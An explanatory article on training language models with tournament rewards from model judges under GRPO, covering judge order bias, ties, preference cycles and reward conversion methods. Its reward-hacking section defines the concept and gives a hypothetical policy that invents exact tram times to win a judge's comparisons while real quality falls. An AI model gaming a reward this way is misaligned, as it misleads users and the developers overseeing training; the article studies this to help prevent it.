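# Tournament rewards from model judges in reinforcement learning, and the risk of reward hacking

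## Reinforcement learning with a model as judge

In reinforcement learning, a language model answers a prompt, a procedure gives the answer a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers with high rewards more likely. When the prompt is an arithmetic problem or a programming exercise, a short program called a verifier can calculate the reward by comparing the answer with a known one or by running tests on the code. No such program exists for a short story or a week's travel plan, so developers have turned to a second language model, the judge, to evaluate those answers.

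One way to use the judge is to have it compare answers to the same prompt, two or a few at a time. The training software then calculates each answer's reward, called a tournament reward, from its wins and losses. The main systems that use tournament rewards date from 2025 and 2026, and they change little else in the training procedure.

### One training step

Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it assigns a probability to each possible answer. In each training step, the policy generates N answers to a prompt, such as a request for a three-day itinerary in Lisbon. These answers, called a group, differ because sampling involves chance. Each answer receives a reward, and the algorithm slightly adjusts the policy's parameters to make the better-rewarded answers more probable and the others less probable. The updated policy then answers the next prompts. This kind of training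 is called on-policy because the model learns from answers it has just produced.

The tournament systems mostly use or adapt Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to improve a model's mathematics. Its central quantity is the advantage, which measures how far an answer's reward lies above or below the average of its group:

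A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_N)) / std(r_1, …, r_N)

Here r_i is the reward of answer i, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in answer i gets the same advantage. GRPO derives from an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which needs another network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward as that estimate, which saves the memory the extra network would take.

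Suppose four Lisbon itineraries receive 8, 6, 5 and 5 points out of ten. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation about 1.22, so the advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The itinerary with 8 points becomes more likely, the two with 5 points become less likely, and the one with 6 gives no push in either direction. If the scores had been 9.0, 8.8, 8.7 and 8.7, the mean would be 8.8 and the gaps a tenth as large, but the advantages would be the same. GRPO discards the general level of the scores and their spread, and keeps only how the answers stand relative to one another. It is therefore very important that the judge puts the answers in the right order, and tiny differences caused by noise can do harm. If all four scores are identical, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them.

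Dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to prompts on which nearly all answers succeed or nearly all fail, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. If a verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a single correct answer among eight has an advantage of 2.65, while each of four correct answers among eight has an advantage of 1. Some implementations leave out the division for this or other reasons.

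Two further terms limit the update. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than a set margin from its value under the policy that sampled the answers. A penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually the model at the start of training. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains models to solve mathematical problems with tools, drops this penalty to leave more room for exploration.

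Group sizes vary widely. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled 8 in *Tournament-GRPO*, but each was a long research answer that the policy wrote using web searches. Group size matters more for a tournament than for a verifier because the number of possible pairings grows faster than the number of answers.

### Tasks without a verifier

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks as ranging from fully checkable to not checkable at all. Mathematics and code are at one end, where a rule can return 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Questions from many school and university subjects fall in between, since a reference answer exists but a correct reply may word it differently. Creative writing is at the other end. Two good stories on the same theme may have no sentence in common, and readers disagree about which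 is better.

A research report draws on several sources and can take many valid forms, so checking whether it exactly matches a reference report doesn't measure its quality. Older automatic measures, which count the words or phrases an answer shares with a reference text, do poorly on open-ended questions for the same reason.

A program could check only some of what makes a trip plan good, such as whether it stays within budget and whether the museum is open on Monday. If the reward came only from such checks, a plan for a miserable holiday could get full marks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), who train travel-planning and research agents at Alibaba, argue in *ArenaRL* that a plan's quality depends on a trade-off between sound reasoning, the traveller's personal constraints and practical usefulness, which these checks don't measure.

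### From human comparisons to model judges

The first substitute for a verifier was a person. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and players of Atari video games without access to the usual reward. They showed people two clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. In some of the tasks, comparisons were easier to give than absolute scores. People were too slow to judge every attempt, so the researchers fitted a second network, a reward model, to the comparisons and used it to score the rest. They needed only about an hour of human time to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

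The fit used the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each competitor a strength and calculates the probability of a win from the difference between two strengths, much like Elo ratings in chess. If one clip's predicted reward is 1 higher than another's, its predicted chance of winning the comparison is 73%. A difference of 2 raises that to 88%.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (OpenAI, 2022) applied the method to chatbots. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A reward model learned to predict the rankings, and PPO trained the policy on its scores. The training already included a KL penalty, intended to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. The human rankings were themselves an imprecise standard, since the contractors who supplied them agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

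Developers later began prompting a capable language model to choose the better answer, which avoids having to train a reward model first. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4's verdicts on chatbot answers agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. That agreement was measured on finished chatbots and may not last during training, when the policy changes in response to the verdicts. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) used a setup that prompts a language model directly for the reward during training.

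*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey with the same main title as the textbook, describes the change as replacing the probability that a human prefers answer y_1 to answer y_2 with the probability that an AI model does. How close the two probabilities are and how the difference affects the policy are then empirical questions.

Verifiable rewards have become the standard for mathematics and code, partly because they allow much longer training, according to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026). For open-ended tasks, many developers now give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for the specific prompt. Baldo and colleagues object that a rubric rewards only what its author thought to include.

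### Pointwise scores and pairwise comparisons

A judge can give each answer a score on its own, called pointwise scoring, or decide which of two answers to the same prompt is better, called pairwise comparison. Zheng and colleagues described the trade-off in 2023. Pointwise scoring takes only one call to the judge per answer, but it may miss small differences, and the scores are likely to shift if the judge model changes. Pairwise comparison gives the judge an easier decision, but comparing every pair takes more calls, since eight answers make 28 pairs and 64 answers make 2,016.

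A judge is pointwise if it scores each answer alone and pairwise if it judges two answers against each other, regardless of how it was trained. The reward models of 2017 and 2022 learned from comparisons but score each answer alone, so they are pointwise. The judges in *ArenaRL* and *Writing-Zero* output a number for each of two answers, but they are pairwise because each number depends on both answers.

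Some judges read more than two answers at a time. In *GRRM*, a paper on machine translation, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro rank candidate translations and counted how many pairs it put in the right order. Across their external tests, it ordered 56% of pairs correctly when it scored each translation alone and 70% when it read the candidates together. On a set of idioms and slang, where the task was to tell an expert's translation from a machine's, the figures were 51% and 89%. Part of the gap comes from ties, since a judge that gives two unequal translations the same score gets no credit for that pair. That is a fair way to count for GRPO, because a tie between unequal answers loses information. However, the result covers only one judge's accuracy on translations, and reading a group together is similar to a tournament but not the same.

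The GRPO formula needs one number per answer, so comparisons must first be converted into scores. The simplest score is the win rate, the share of its comparisons that an answer wins. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a system for training image generators, uses win rates as r_i and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged.

With a verifier, a rising average reward means that more answers pass the check. The average reward from a tournament within a group doesn't show progress in this way. If every answer is compared with every other and there are no draws, each comparison produces one win and one loss, so the average win rate is exactly one half throughout training, however good or bad the policy becomes. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang and colleagues use the training reward only to check that the computation behaves normally, and they measure progress on a separate benchmark.

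### Reward hacking

A judge's verdicts stand in for something else, the quality that the developers want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the reward used in training the proxy reward and the thing it stands for the true reward. Write J_proxy(π) for the average proxy reward that a policy π earns, and J_true(π) for its average true reward. The two rewards form a hackable pair if there are two policies π and π′ such that

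J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Reward hacking happens when training moves from π to π′ and this raises the measured reward but lowers the quality it was meant to measure. Later authors often use the term a little more broadly. Baldo and colleagues also include cases in which the reward rises and quality stays the same, and this broader sense is the useful one for judges.

The Lisbon itineraries can again serve as an example, with hypothetical numbers. Plans that give an exact minute for every tram tend to win the judge's comparisons because they look precise, so they get positive advantages. After some hundreds of steps, the policy writes only plans of this kind. It has not learned the timetable, so the times are made up. The new plans now win 70% of the judge's comparisons with the starting model's plans, but travellers who tried both would prefer the new plan only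 30% of the time. The starting model, matched with itself, scores 50% on both measures. The proxy reward has therefore risen from 50% to 70% while the true reward has fallen from 50% to 30%, which satisfies both halves of the definition.

The example has to measure both policies against the same opponents, because Skalse and colleagues assume a fixed reward function and a win rate depends on who else is in the group. If each policy were measured only within its own groups, it would average one half, and no improvement or decline would be visible.

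Their main theorem is that, when the policies under consideration include all those that choose at random among their options, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. A judge can therefore rank individual answers correctly and still be hackable. Suppose three answers are truly worth 10, 9 and 0, and the judge scores them 10, 1 and 0. A policy that always gives the middle answer earns a true reward of 9 but a judge's score of 1, while a policy that picks the best or the worst answer with equal probability averages 5 on both. The worse policy gets the higher score from the judge. Since a language model is a policy that chooses at random, almost any judge is hackable in this sense.

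Skalse and colleagues note that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked. In the three-answer example, a policy that kept raising its score from the judge would eventually always give the best answer, with no lasting harm. The theorem implies that some policy changes raise the judge's score but lower the true reward. Only experiments can show whether training makes such changes, which depends on the judge, the policy and how long the optimisation runs. These experiments are difficult because nobody can directly observe the true reward for a story or an itinerary. Researchers estimate it with human readers, outside benchmarks, or an unseen judge, meaning one that supplied no reward in training.

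The usefulness of a tournament reward therefore depends on whether the signal is steady and whether the policy learns the quality the judge was meant to assess, rather than only what wins with that judge. The signal is steady if the same answers would get similar rewards in a repeat of the tournament, and if the policy keeps receiving useful differences in reward as its answers improve. Either condition can hold without the other. If a judge always picked the longer itinerary, for example, the signal would be perfectly steady, but the policy would learn to write long itineraries.

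## How a judge compares answers, and the errors it makes

Every tournament reward starts with a single call to the judge. *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes the full prompt used for mathematics. It contains the problem, the correct final answer, and two of the policy's solutions, labelled A and B. The judge must compare the final answers and the quality of the reasoning in under 500 words, then finish with A, B or Tie. It can see the correct answer because the system calls it only when a verifier has marked all eight solutions right or all eight wrong. Without the judge, every advantage in those cases would be zero.

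In one example, the problem is to find how many different total scores are possible in a ten-question quiz with an unusual marking scheme. The correct answer is 27. Solution A is a guess of 41 with almost no working. Solution B uses small cases to derive a rule that each question adds two possible scores, and answers 20. The judge chose B because it attempted a derivation and because 20 is closer to 27. The first reason is fair, since the rule holds for up to three questions and fails at the fourth. The second is weak, because a wrong count can be close to the right one by luck.

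The software then records the verdict as a score for the first answer, A. The score is γ if A wins, 1/2 for a tie and 1 − γ if B wins, where γ is more than 1/2 and at most 1. If γ is 0.9, for example, the winner gets 0.9 and the loser 0.1. With a smaller γ, the software treats each verdict as less certain.

In *ArenaRL*, Zhang and colleagues give the judge each agent's reasoning, tool calls and final answer, with a rubric that covers all three. The judge scores the quality of each agent's attempt. Their list of inputs doesn't include the tools' replies, so the judge could see that an agent had looked up a museum's opening hours without seeing what the hours were.

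*Tournament-GRPO* gives the judge a question, a rubric that GPT-4o wrote for that question before training, and either two or four reports. The judge must pick one report out of two, or two out of four. Picking two out of four determines the better report in four of the six possible pairs with one call, but it doesn't rank the two winners against each other, or the two losers. The translation judge in *GRRM* reads the whole group of translations at once. It writes a comparison, then a ranking, then scores that must follow the ranking.

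When a judge reads three or more answers together, its preference between two of them can change depending on the other answers, an error that can't occur when the prompt contains only two. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had two Llama 3 models rank three answers, then replaced one and had the models rank them again. The models reversed their preference between the two unchanged answers in 7% to 17% of cases.

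### Order bias

The order in which a judge sees two answers affects its verdict. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) had four small open models judge the same pairs in both orders. Swapping the answers changed the winner in 32% to 50% of pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark that records which answer in each pair is better, and in 17% to 38% of pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench. Showing 100 pairs again in the same order changed no verdicts, so chance variation doesn't explain the result. Other setups are less repeatable. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), re-running identical prompts changed about 3% of one judge's verdicts.

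A judge can choose the same answer after the order of the two answers is swapped and still be wrong. In the study by Shaik and colleagues, these stable verdicts agreed with the reference on JudgeBench only 60% to 69% of the time.

Order matters most when the answers are close in quality, as they usually are in a GRPO group. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 13 judges on sets of six answers, showing them every pair in both orders. When the answers came from six models of very different ability, Gemini-2.5-Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on 7% of pairs. When all six came from the same model, Gemini-2.5-Pro was inconsistent on 25% of pairs and Llama-3.1-8B on 57%. The measure also counts a win in one order and a tie in the other as inconsistent. Feng and colleagues did not train a policy with these judges, but the answers from a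 single model are a good stand-in for a GRPO group.

Judges differ in which position they favour. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 order-sensitive verdicts on a set of summaries, and in 87% of them it chose whichever summary came second in both orders. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave only 142 such verdicts and favoured the second position much less strongly. In *The Format is the Filter* (2026), Gondara, Novikova and colleagues found the opposite bias in a Nemotron model. When shown the same answer twice, the model declared a tie only 42% of the time and otherwise mostly favoured the first copy.

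Gondara and colleagues also ran a tournament, but they used it to choose fine-tuning data, not as a reward. They compared each pair once and always showed the answer from earlier in their list first. Among prompts with four answers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked the last answer in the list 44.6% of the time, and Nemotron picked the first 67.5% of the time. Without an order effect, both figures would be about 25%. DeepSeek's bias in a single comparison was small, about a third of a point on a scale from −2 to 2, but the last answer benefited from it in all three of its matches. The same schedule in reinforcement learning would reward answers partly for their place in a list.

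The most direct remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and combine the results. Zhang and colleagues do this by adding the two sets of scores. Judging both orders doubles the number of calls, so comparing all pairs among eight answers takes 56 instead of 28. Combining the results also makes real preferences look weaker, because a pair whose verdict flips counts as roughly even. When *Who Judges Matters* (2026) kept only the pairs with consistent verdicts, the preference it studied came out about three times as strong.

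Zhou and colleagues judge each pair once, in random order. On average, position bias then favours no particular answer, but it still affects each verdict. If a judge always picked the answer it read first, judging both orders would make every pair a draw, and the policy would learn nothing. With a single call in random order, each verdict would be random, and some answers would win more often by chance. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would turn these chance differences into advantages of the usual size.

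Zhou and colleagues also store every verdict in both directions, so a 0.9 for A against B also appears as a 0.1 for B against A. These mirrored records require no extra calls to the judge and keep the data consistent, but they add no information. If the judge chose A because of its position, both records contain the mistake.

A system may be able to get some of the benefit of a second call without making one for every pair. Shaik and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a judge's internal activations just before its verdict to predict whether the verdict would flip. Given one JudgeBench pair whose verdict would flip and one whose verdict wouldn't, the classifier gave the first the higher risk 62% to 85% of the time, depending on the judge. A system could make the second call only for high-risk pairs, though Shaik and colleagues did not test how much computation this would save.

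Another option is to train the judge itself. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained one on examples with changes in order, length and formatting that should not affect the verdict. Their largest version agreed with human verdicts on 77% of a test set, up from 70% for the model they started with, but this measures general accuracy, not order bias alone. Telling the judge to ignore order is not enough. Tripathi and colleagues did so in their prompt, but they still left GPT models out of their study, partly because of a strong order bias.

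### Ties and forced choices

When two answers are equally good, a judge should be able to declare a tie. Tripathi and colleagues tested this with prompts that set three formatting rules, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. They took answers that followed all the rules and made them more assertive, wordier or more flattering without breaking any rule. The judges were told to consider only the formatting, so the right verdict was a tie. In pairwise comparison, they declared a tie in 2% to 7% of cases, although the prompt offered that option. When the same judges scored each answer alone, the scores were equal in 85% to 93% of cases.

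The judge in *Tournament-GRPO* cannot declare a tie. When two reports are equally good, its choice will depend on style, position or chance, and the winner gets the same point as for a clear win. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) uses the term "pairwise–pointwise gap" for cases where a judge decisively prefers one of two answers that it cannot reliably tell apart when it scores each alone. *Tournament-GRPO* shuffles the reports and can repeat the tournament several times, which helps to average out the effects of position and chance, but repetition does not correct a consistent preference for a style, such as an assertive tone.

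Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that adding a tie option increased order bias and made their judges' verdicts contradict one another more often.

Pointwise scoring has the opposite fault of producing too many ties. The judges that Gondara and colleagues tested used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values on a scale from 0 to 100, mostly multiples of five. At least two answers shared the top score in 40% to 47% of prompts, compared with 4% to 10% in the tournament. These ties lose information, but forcing a choice between equally good answers trains the policy to prefer one for no good reason.

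### Is comparison more reliable than scoring?

*Who can we trust?* (2026) repeats the common claim that pairwise comparisons tend to be more stable than absolute scores and closer to human judgement. The designers of tournament rewards rely on this claim. Zhang and colleagues argue that as a policy improves, its answers get similar scores, perhaps all between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. In an example from their training, scoring the same answers again changed the scores by about as much as they differed between answers.

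*GRRM* has some of the best evidence for the claim. Besides the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Yang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 put 52% of translation pairs in the right order when it scored each translation alone and 68% when it read them together. But a small model trained on comparisons reached 62% when it scored each translation alone, while their group judge, trained from the same base model, reached 64%. The two were far apart only on idioms and slang, where the group judge reached 74% and the other model 59%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training on comparisons, even if the trained judge scores each answer alone.

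Zhou and colleagues trained with each method, keeping the rest of the system unchanged. The average benchmark score was 53.5 with the tournament and 51.3 with pointwise scoring. However, the pointwise judge could only award 0, 0.5 or 1, and its prompt reserved 0 for incorrect solutions, so it could do little to distinguish between the eight solutions when all were wrong. A finer scale might have narrowed the gap.

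The strongest evidence against the claim comes from Tripathi and colleagues, who recorded which answer each judge preferred in pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions not to change the facts, and the judges evaluated the pair again. The rewritten answer won about 35% of the time in pairwise comparison but only 9% with pointwise scores. The gap appeared for all four judges and all three kinds of rewriting, with the rewritten answer winning 26% to 43% of the time in comparisons and 7% to 12% with scores.

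Two things probably exaggerate the difference. A rewritten answer must get a strictly higher score to count as a flip, so a method that often produces ties will flip less often, regardless of how well it judges. The experiment also has no neutral rewrite, so it can't separate the effect of an assertive tone from the effect of general polishing by a capable model.

Still, a second experiment suggests that pointwise scoring wasn't just insensitive to differences between answers. Using the formatting prompts, the researchers matched an answer that followed every rule against one that broke some of them. Both methods usually picked the right answer. When the rule-breaking answer was written in an assertive tone, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially if the answer broke only one or two rules, while pointwise accuracy stayed about the same. The judges were four open models from 2024. Formatting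 rules also suit scoring well because a judge can check them one by one, and it is unknown whether scoring would be as reliable for stories or travel plans.

Other results also count against the idea that comparing answers is generally better than scoring them individually. In the study by Gondara and colleagues, the answer with the highest 0–100 score was the reference's best answer for 54% to 62% of prompts. The tournament winner was the best answer for 38% to 54%, and a random choice would be for 36%. However, the tournament's fixed order hurt its results, and the reference was GPT-4's scores rather than human verdicts. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) reports that a model's pointwise scores had a correlation of 0.91 with scores fitted to human pairwise judgements, compared with 0.85 for experts' own direct scores. Those correlations were across a whole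 collection of texts, which is an easier test than ordering eight answers from one policy.

Pointwise scoring also has order effects when the judge scores an answer against several criteria. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), changing the order of the criteria gave a different top answer on 15% to 41% of prompts.

Feng and colleagues found that, for Gemini-2.5-Pro, the two methods agreed 69% of the time when the answers came from different models and 33% when they all came from the same model. At least one method must often be wrong on close answers, but the figures don't show which.

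A judge draws more distinctions when it compares answers. Some reflect real differences in quality, but others reflect only tone or the order in which the answers appear. Comparison seems most useful when a flaw, such as a mistranslated idiom, is hard to notice without a better answer alongside it, and least useful when the judge is grading against a checklist.

### Preference cycles

A judge may prefer itinerary A to B because its timings are precise, B to C because it is cheaper, and C to A because its pace is more relaxed. Each verdict is defensible, but together they form an intransitive cycle, so no ranking fits all three. If a judge decided every pair by tossing a coin, a quarter of all triples would form such cycles on average.

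Xu and colleagues found intransitive verdicts in 4% to 8% of triples with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, and in 21% to 23% with GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is close to the rate expected from random verdicts. Tripathi and colleagues measured 8% and 11% for two Llama 3 models. For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) found only 0.8% to 4.1% among summaries. At least half of the documents had no cycles, and the cycles were concentrated in a few documents, typically ones with summaries of similar quality. All these studies used finished answers and did not follow a policy through training.

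Some cycles come from order bias. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo gave 17% to 44% fewer intransitive verdicts when they averaged its judgments over both orders than when they used a random order. Averaging did not help GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose verdicts depended so heavily on position that many pairs came out close to even. GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles among verdicts that were the same in both orders, so order bias is not the only cause.

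The results of Feng and colleagues suggest that the order in which two answers are shown causes more inconsistency than cycles do. Six answers make 15 pairs, and judging each pair in both orders gives 30 verdicts. When all six answers came from a single model, an average of 4.1 of Gemini-2.5-Pro's verdicts would have had to change to produce a consistent ranking. About 3.8 of the 15 pairs (25%) were judged inconsistently between the two orders, and each of these needs at least one change. That leaves about 0.3 changes per question for cycles and any other contradictions.

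Feng and colleagues think that judges apply different criteria to different pairs. When they had a judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair, inconsistency between orders fell by 16% and the number of changes needed for a consistent ranking fell by 11%. Xu and colleagues got only a slight improvement from a checklist. They found that asking the judge to reason step by step reduced order bias but produced more cycles. *TrustJudge* (2025) uses the probabilities behind a judge's verdicts instead of the verdicts alone, which lowered the rate of intransitivity in sets of five answers by 11 to 37 percentage points.

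A group of eight answers contains 56 triples. If the judge compares every pair, a 5% cycle rate produces about three cycles, and a 15% rate produces about eight. Each answer in a cycle beats one of the other two and loses to the other, so any difference in their rewards must come from their other matches or from the method that turns verdicts into numbers.

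## Turning wins and losses into a reward

GRPO needs one number per answer, and there are several ways to compute it from a set of verdicts. GRPO uses only how the answers' numbers compare with one another, so two methods have different effects only if they order the answers differently or give different relative sizes to the gaps between them.

The examples below use four Lisbon itineraries, named A, B, C and D in order from best to worst. The judge picks the better itinerary in each comparison unless an example gives a different verdict.

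### Counting wins

The reward in *Pref-GRPO* is the win rate over all pairs:

w_i = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ_{j≠i} 1[i beats j]

The bracket equals 1 if the judge prefers answer i to answer j, and 0 otherwise. Four itineraries make six pairs. A wins all three of its comparisons, B two, C one and D none, so the win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Their mean is 1/2 and their standard deviation is 0.37, which gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training should make A much more likely, B somewhat more likely, C somewhat less likely and D much less likely.

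A win rate records how many opponents an answer beat, but not which ones or by how much. Suppose a pointwise judge gave the itineraries 9, 5, 4.9 and 4.8 out of ten. The advantages from those scores would be 1.73, −0.52, −0.58 and −0.63, so training would make B less likely. Win rates make B more likely, because it beat two slightly worse itineraries. If the scores are accurate, the win rate loses the useful information that A is far better than the others. The argument for discarding margins is that a judge's small score differences are often noise, in which case only the order is worth keeping.

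Suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and prefers all three to D. A, B and C each win two of their three comparisons, so each has an advantage of 0.58, and D has an advantage of −1.73. The policy learns to avoid D but learns nothing about which of the others is best. Any conversion that gives A, B and C the same reward and D a lower one produces these same advantages, because standardising removes differences in the size of the gap.

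The Copeland score, an answer's wins minus its losses, is closely related to the win rate. *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) uses it to rank texts based on a model's pairwise preferences. If the judge makes no errors, the scores of N texts form the sequence N − 1, N − 3, and so on down to −(N − 1), which for four itineraries is 3, 1, −1, −3. The distance between the measured scores and this sequence helps estimate how often the judge errs, but it can't reveal a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer texts.

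Without draws, the Copeland score is a linear rescaling of the win rate, so GRPO computes the same advantages from both. With draws, the advantages differ slightly, because the *Pref-GRPO* formula gives a draw no credit, like a loss, while a Copeland count treats it as half a win. If A and B draw and the other results stay as in the consistent ordering, C's advantage is −0.30 with win rates and −0.47 with Copeland scores.

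### Ranks and points

In *ArenaRL*, Zhang and colleagues turn the results into a ranking before they calculate any reward. The best answer has rank 0, the worst has rank N − 1, and the reward is

r_i = 1 − rank_i / (N − 1)

They rank the answers differently in each type of tournament. If every answer meets every other, they sort by win rate. In a knockout, they sort by how far each answer got and break ties by the average of the judge's scores in its matches. In a Swiss tournament, where answers with equal records meet, they sort by total wins and then by the Buchholz score, the total wins of an answer's past opponents, so an answer that faced stronger opponents ranks above another with the same number of wins.

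Ranks give the same rewards as win rates for the consistent ordering, but the two can differ when the results are less consistent. A strict ranking of eight answers always produces the advantages 1.53, 1.09, 0.65 and 0.22 and their negatives, however much the answers differ. In the cycle among A, B and C, a strict ranking has to break the tie, and whichever itinerary comes third gets an advantage of −0.45 instead of the 0.58 it would get from win rates. Training then lowers its probability even though its record is as good as those of the other two.

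Yang and colleagues, in *Tournament-GRPO*, count points instead. An answer earns one point for each round it survives, and the points add up over several repeats of the tournament with the answers reshuffled. The software then rescales the totals s_i so that the lowest in the group becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

r_i = (s_i − min s) / (max s − min s)

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero when all totals are equal.

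Suppose A beats D and B beats C in the first round, and A beats B in the final. The points for A, B, C and D are 2, 1, 0 and 0, the rewards 1, 1/2, 0 and 0, and the advantages 1.51, 0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. The knockout identifies the best itinerary but doesn't distinguish C from D, which never met.

Another draw distorts the rewards more. If A meets B in the first round, B goes out and C reaches the final by beating D. B, the second-best itinerary, then has an advantage of −0.90, while C, the third-best, has 0.30, even though every verdict was correct.

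Repeating the tournament with new draws corrects the order of the responses but not the spacing between their rewards. Averaged over the three possible draws, A earns 2 points, B 2/3, C 1/3 and D 0. A wins a point in every round, which raises the mean above B's total. The advantages approach 1.65, −0.11, −0.55 and −0.99, so B ends up slightly below zero, whereas it gets 0.45 when every pair is compared. Repeated knockouts therefore train the policy mainly to imitate the winner, because of the scoring rule rather than the judge's verdicts on B.

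Yang and colleagues used eight answers and gave an answer one point for each round it won. In one knockout, the winner gets 3 points, the runner-up gets 2, the two losing semifinalists get 1 each, and the other four get none. In their alternative format, the judge picks two answers out of four, so two answers get 2 points, two get 1, and four get none. They considered awarding more points in later rounds, but decided against it because that would have added another setting to tune.

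### Answers that met different opponents

Win rates compare answers fairly only if the answers faced opponents of similar strength. In the knockout where A met B first, B has a win rate of 0 from one match and C has 1/2 from two. The difference comes entirely from the pairings, since B lost to the best itinerary and C beat the worst. In a larger group, an answer that wins two of three matches against the weakest members will likewise appear better than one that wins one of three against the strongest.

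*Tournament Style RL* compares each sampled answer with the same small set of ranked reference answers. The answer's reward is the share of these comparisons it wins.

*Reasoning Arena* needs a different solution, because Zhou and colleagues start judging before the whole group has been written. As soon as the policy finishes a solution, the judge compares it with three that arrived earlier: the current best, the current worst and the median. The number and quality of a solution's opponents therefore depend partly on when it arrived. Zhou and colleagues estimate each solution's strength with the Bradley-Terry model, which takes the opponents into account. If β_i is the strength of solution i, its predicted chance of beating solution j is

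P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_i − β_j)))

The software looks for the strengths that minimise

L(β) = −Σ [o_ij log P(i beats j) + (1 − o_ij) log P(j beats i)] + ½ Σ β_i²

Here o_ij is the recorded result, such as 0.9 for a win or 1/2 for a tie. The first sum counts each match twice, once from each side. The first part is large when the predicted probabilities disagree with the results, and the second part penalizes extreme strengths. Without this penalty, and with wins recorded as 1, an unbeaten solution would have no best strength, since raising β_i would always improve the fit. The penalty also gives definite strengths when no chain of matches connects two parts of the group.

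The fitted win probabilities stay moderate when there is little evidence. After a single match recorded as 1 to 0, the model gives the winner a 74% chance of winning again. If the win is recorded as 0.9, the chance is 69%. Zhou and colleagues then rescale the strengths to run from 0 to 1, which has practically no effect because GRPO standardises them afterwards.

Fitting the model to the first knockout, with wins recorded as 1, gives A a strength of 0.98, B 0.08, D −0.40 and C −0.65. D ranks above C because D lost to A, the winner, while C lost to B, the runner-up. This ranking is wrong, since C is the better itinerary. In the other two possible draws, the itinerary that lost to A is better than the one that lost to the runner-up, so the inference is reasonable and is correct in two of the three draws.

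The table gives the advantages for each case.

| Matches and conversion | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, consistent verdicts: win rate | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| All pairs, cycle among A, B and C: win rate | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| Knockout, A–D and B–C first: points | 1.51 | 0.30 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Knockout, A–D and B–C first: Bradley-Terry | 1.57 | 0.12 | −1.05 | −0.65 |
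| Knockout, A–B and C–D first: points | 1.51 | −0.90 | 0.30 | −0.90 |
| Knockout, A–B and C–D first: Bradley-Terry | 1.57 | −0.65 | 0.12 | −1.05 |

In the last row the model correctly ranks B above D, which the points do not, but it still ranks C above B. No statistical method can recover the result of a match that never took place. When every pair has met, fitting the model adds almost nothing. For the consistent ordering it gives advantages of 1.35, 0.43, −0.43 and −1.35, nearly the same as those from the win rates.

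### Elo ratings

Elo ratings rest on the same logistic curve but update after each match instead of fitting all matches together. In the version that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, the expected score of A against B is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the match, A's rating R_A changes by K(S_A − E_A), where S_A is 1 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and E_A is A's expected score given the two ratings before the match. A difference of 400 points means odds of ten to one in favor of the higher-rated model. The constant K sets how far one result can move a rating. Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, uses K = 4.

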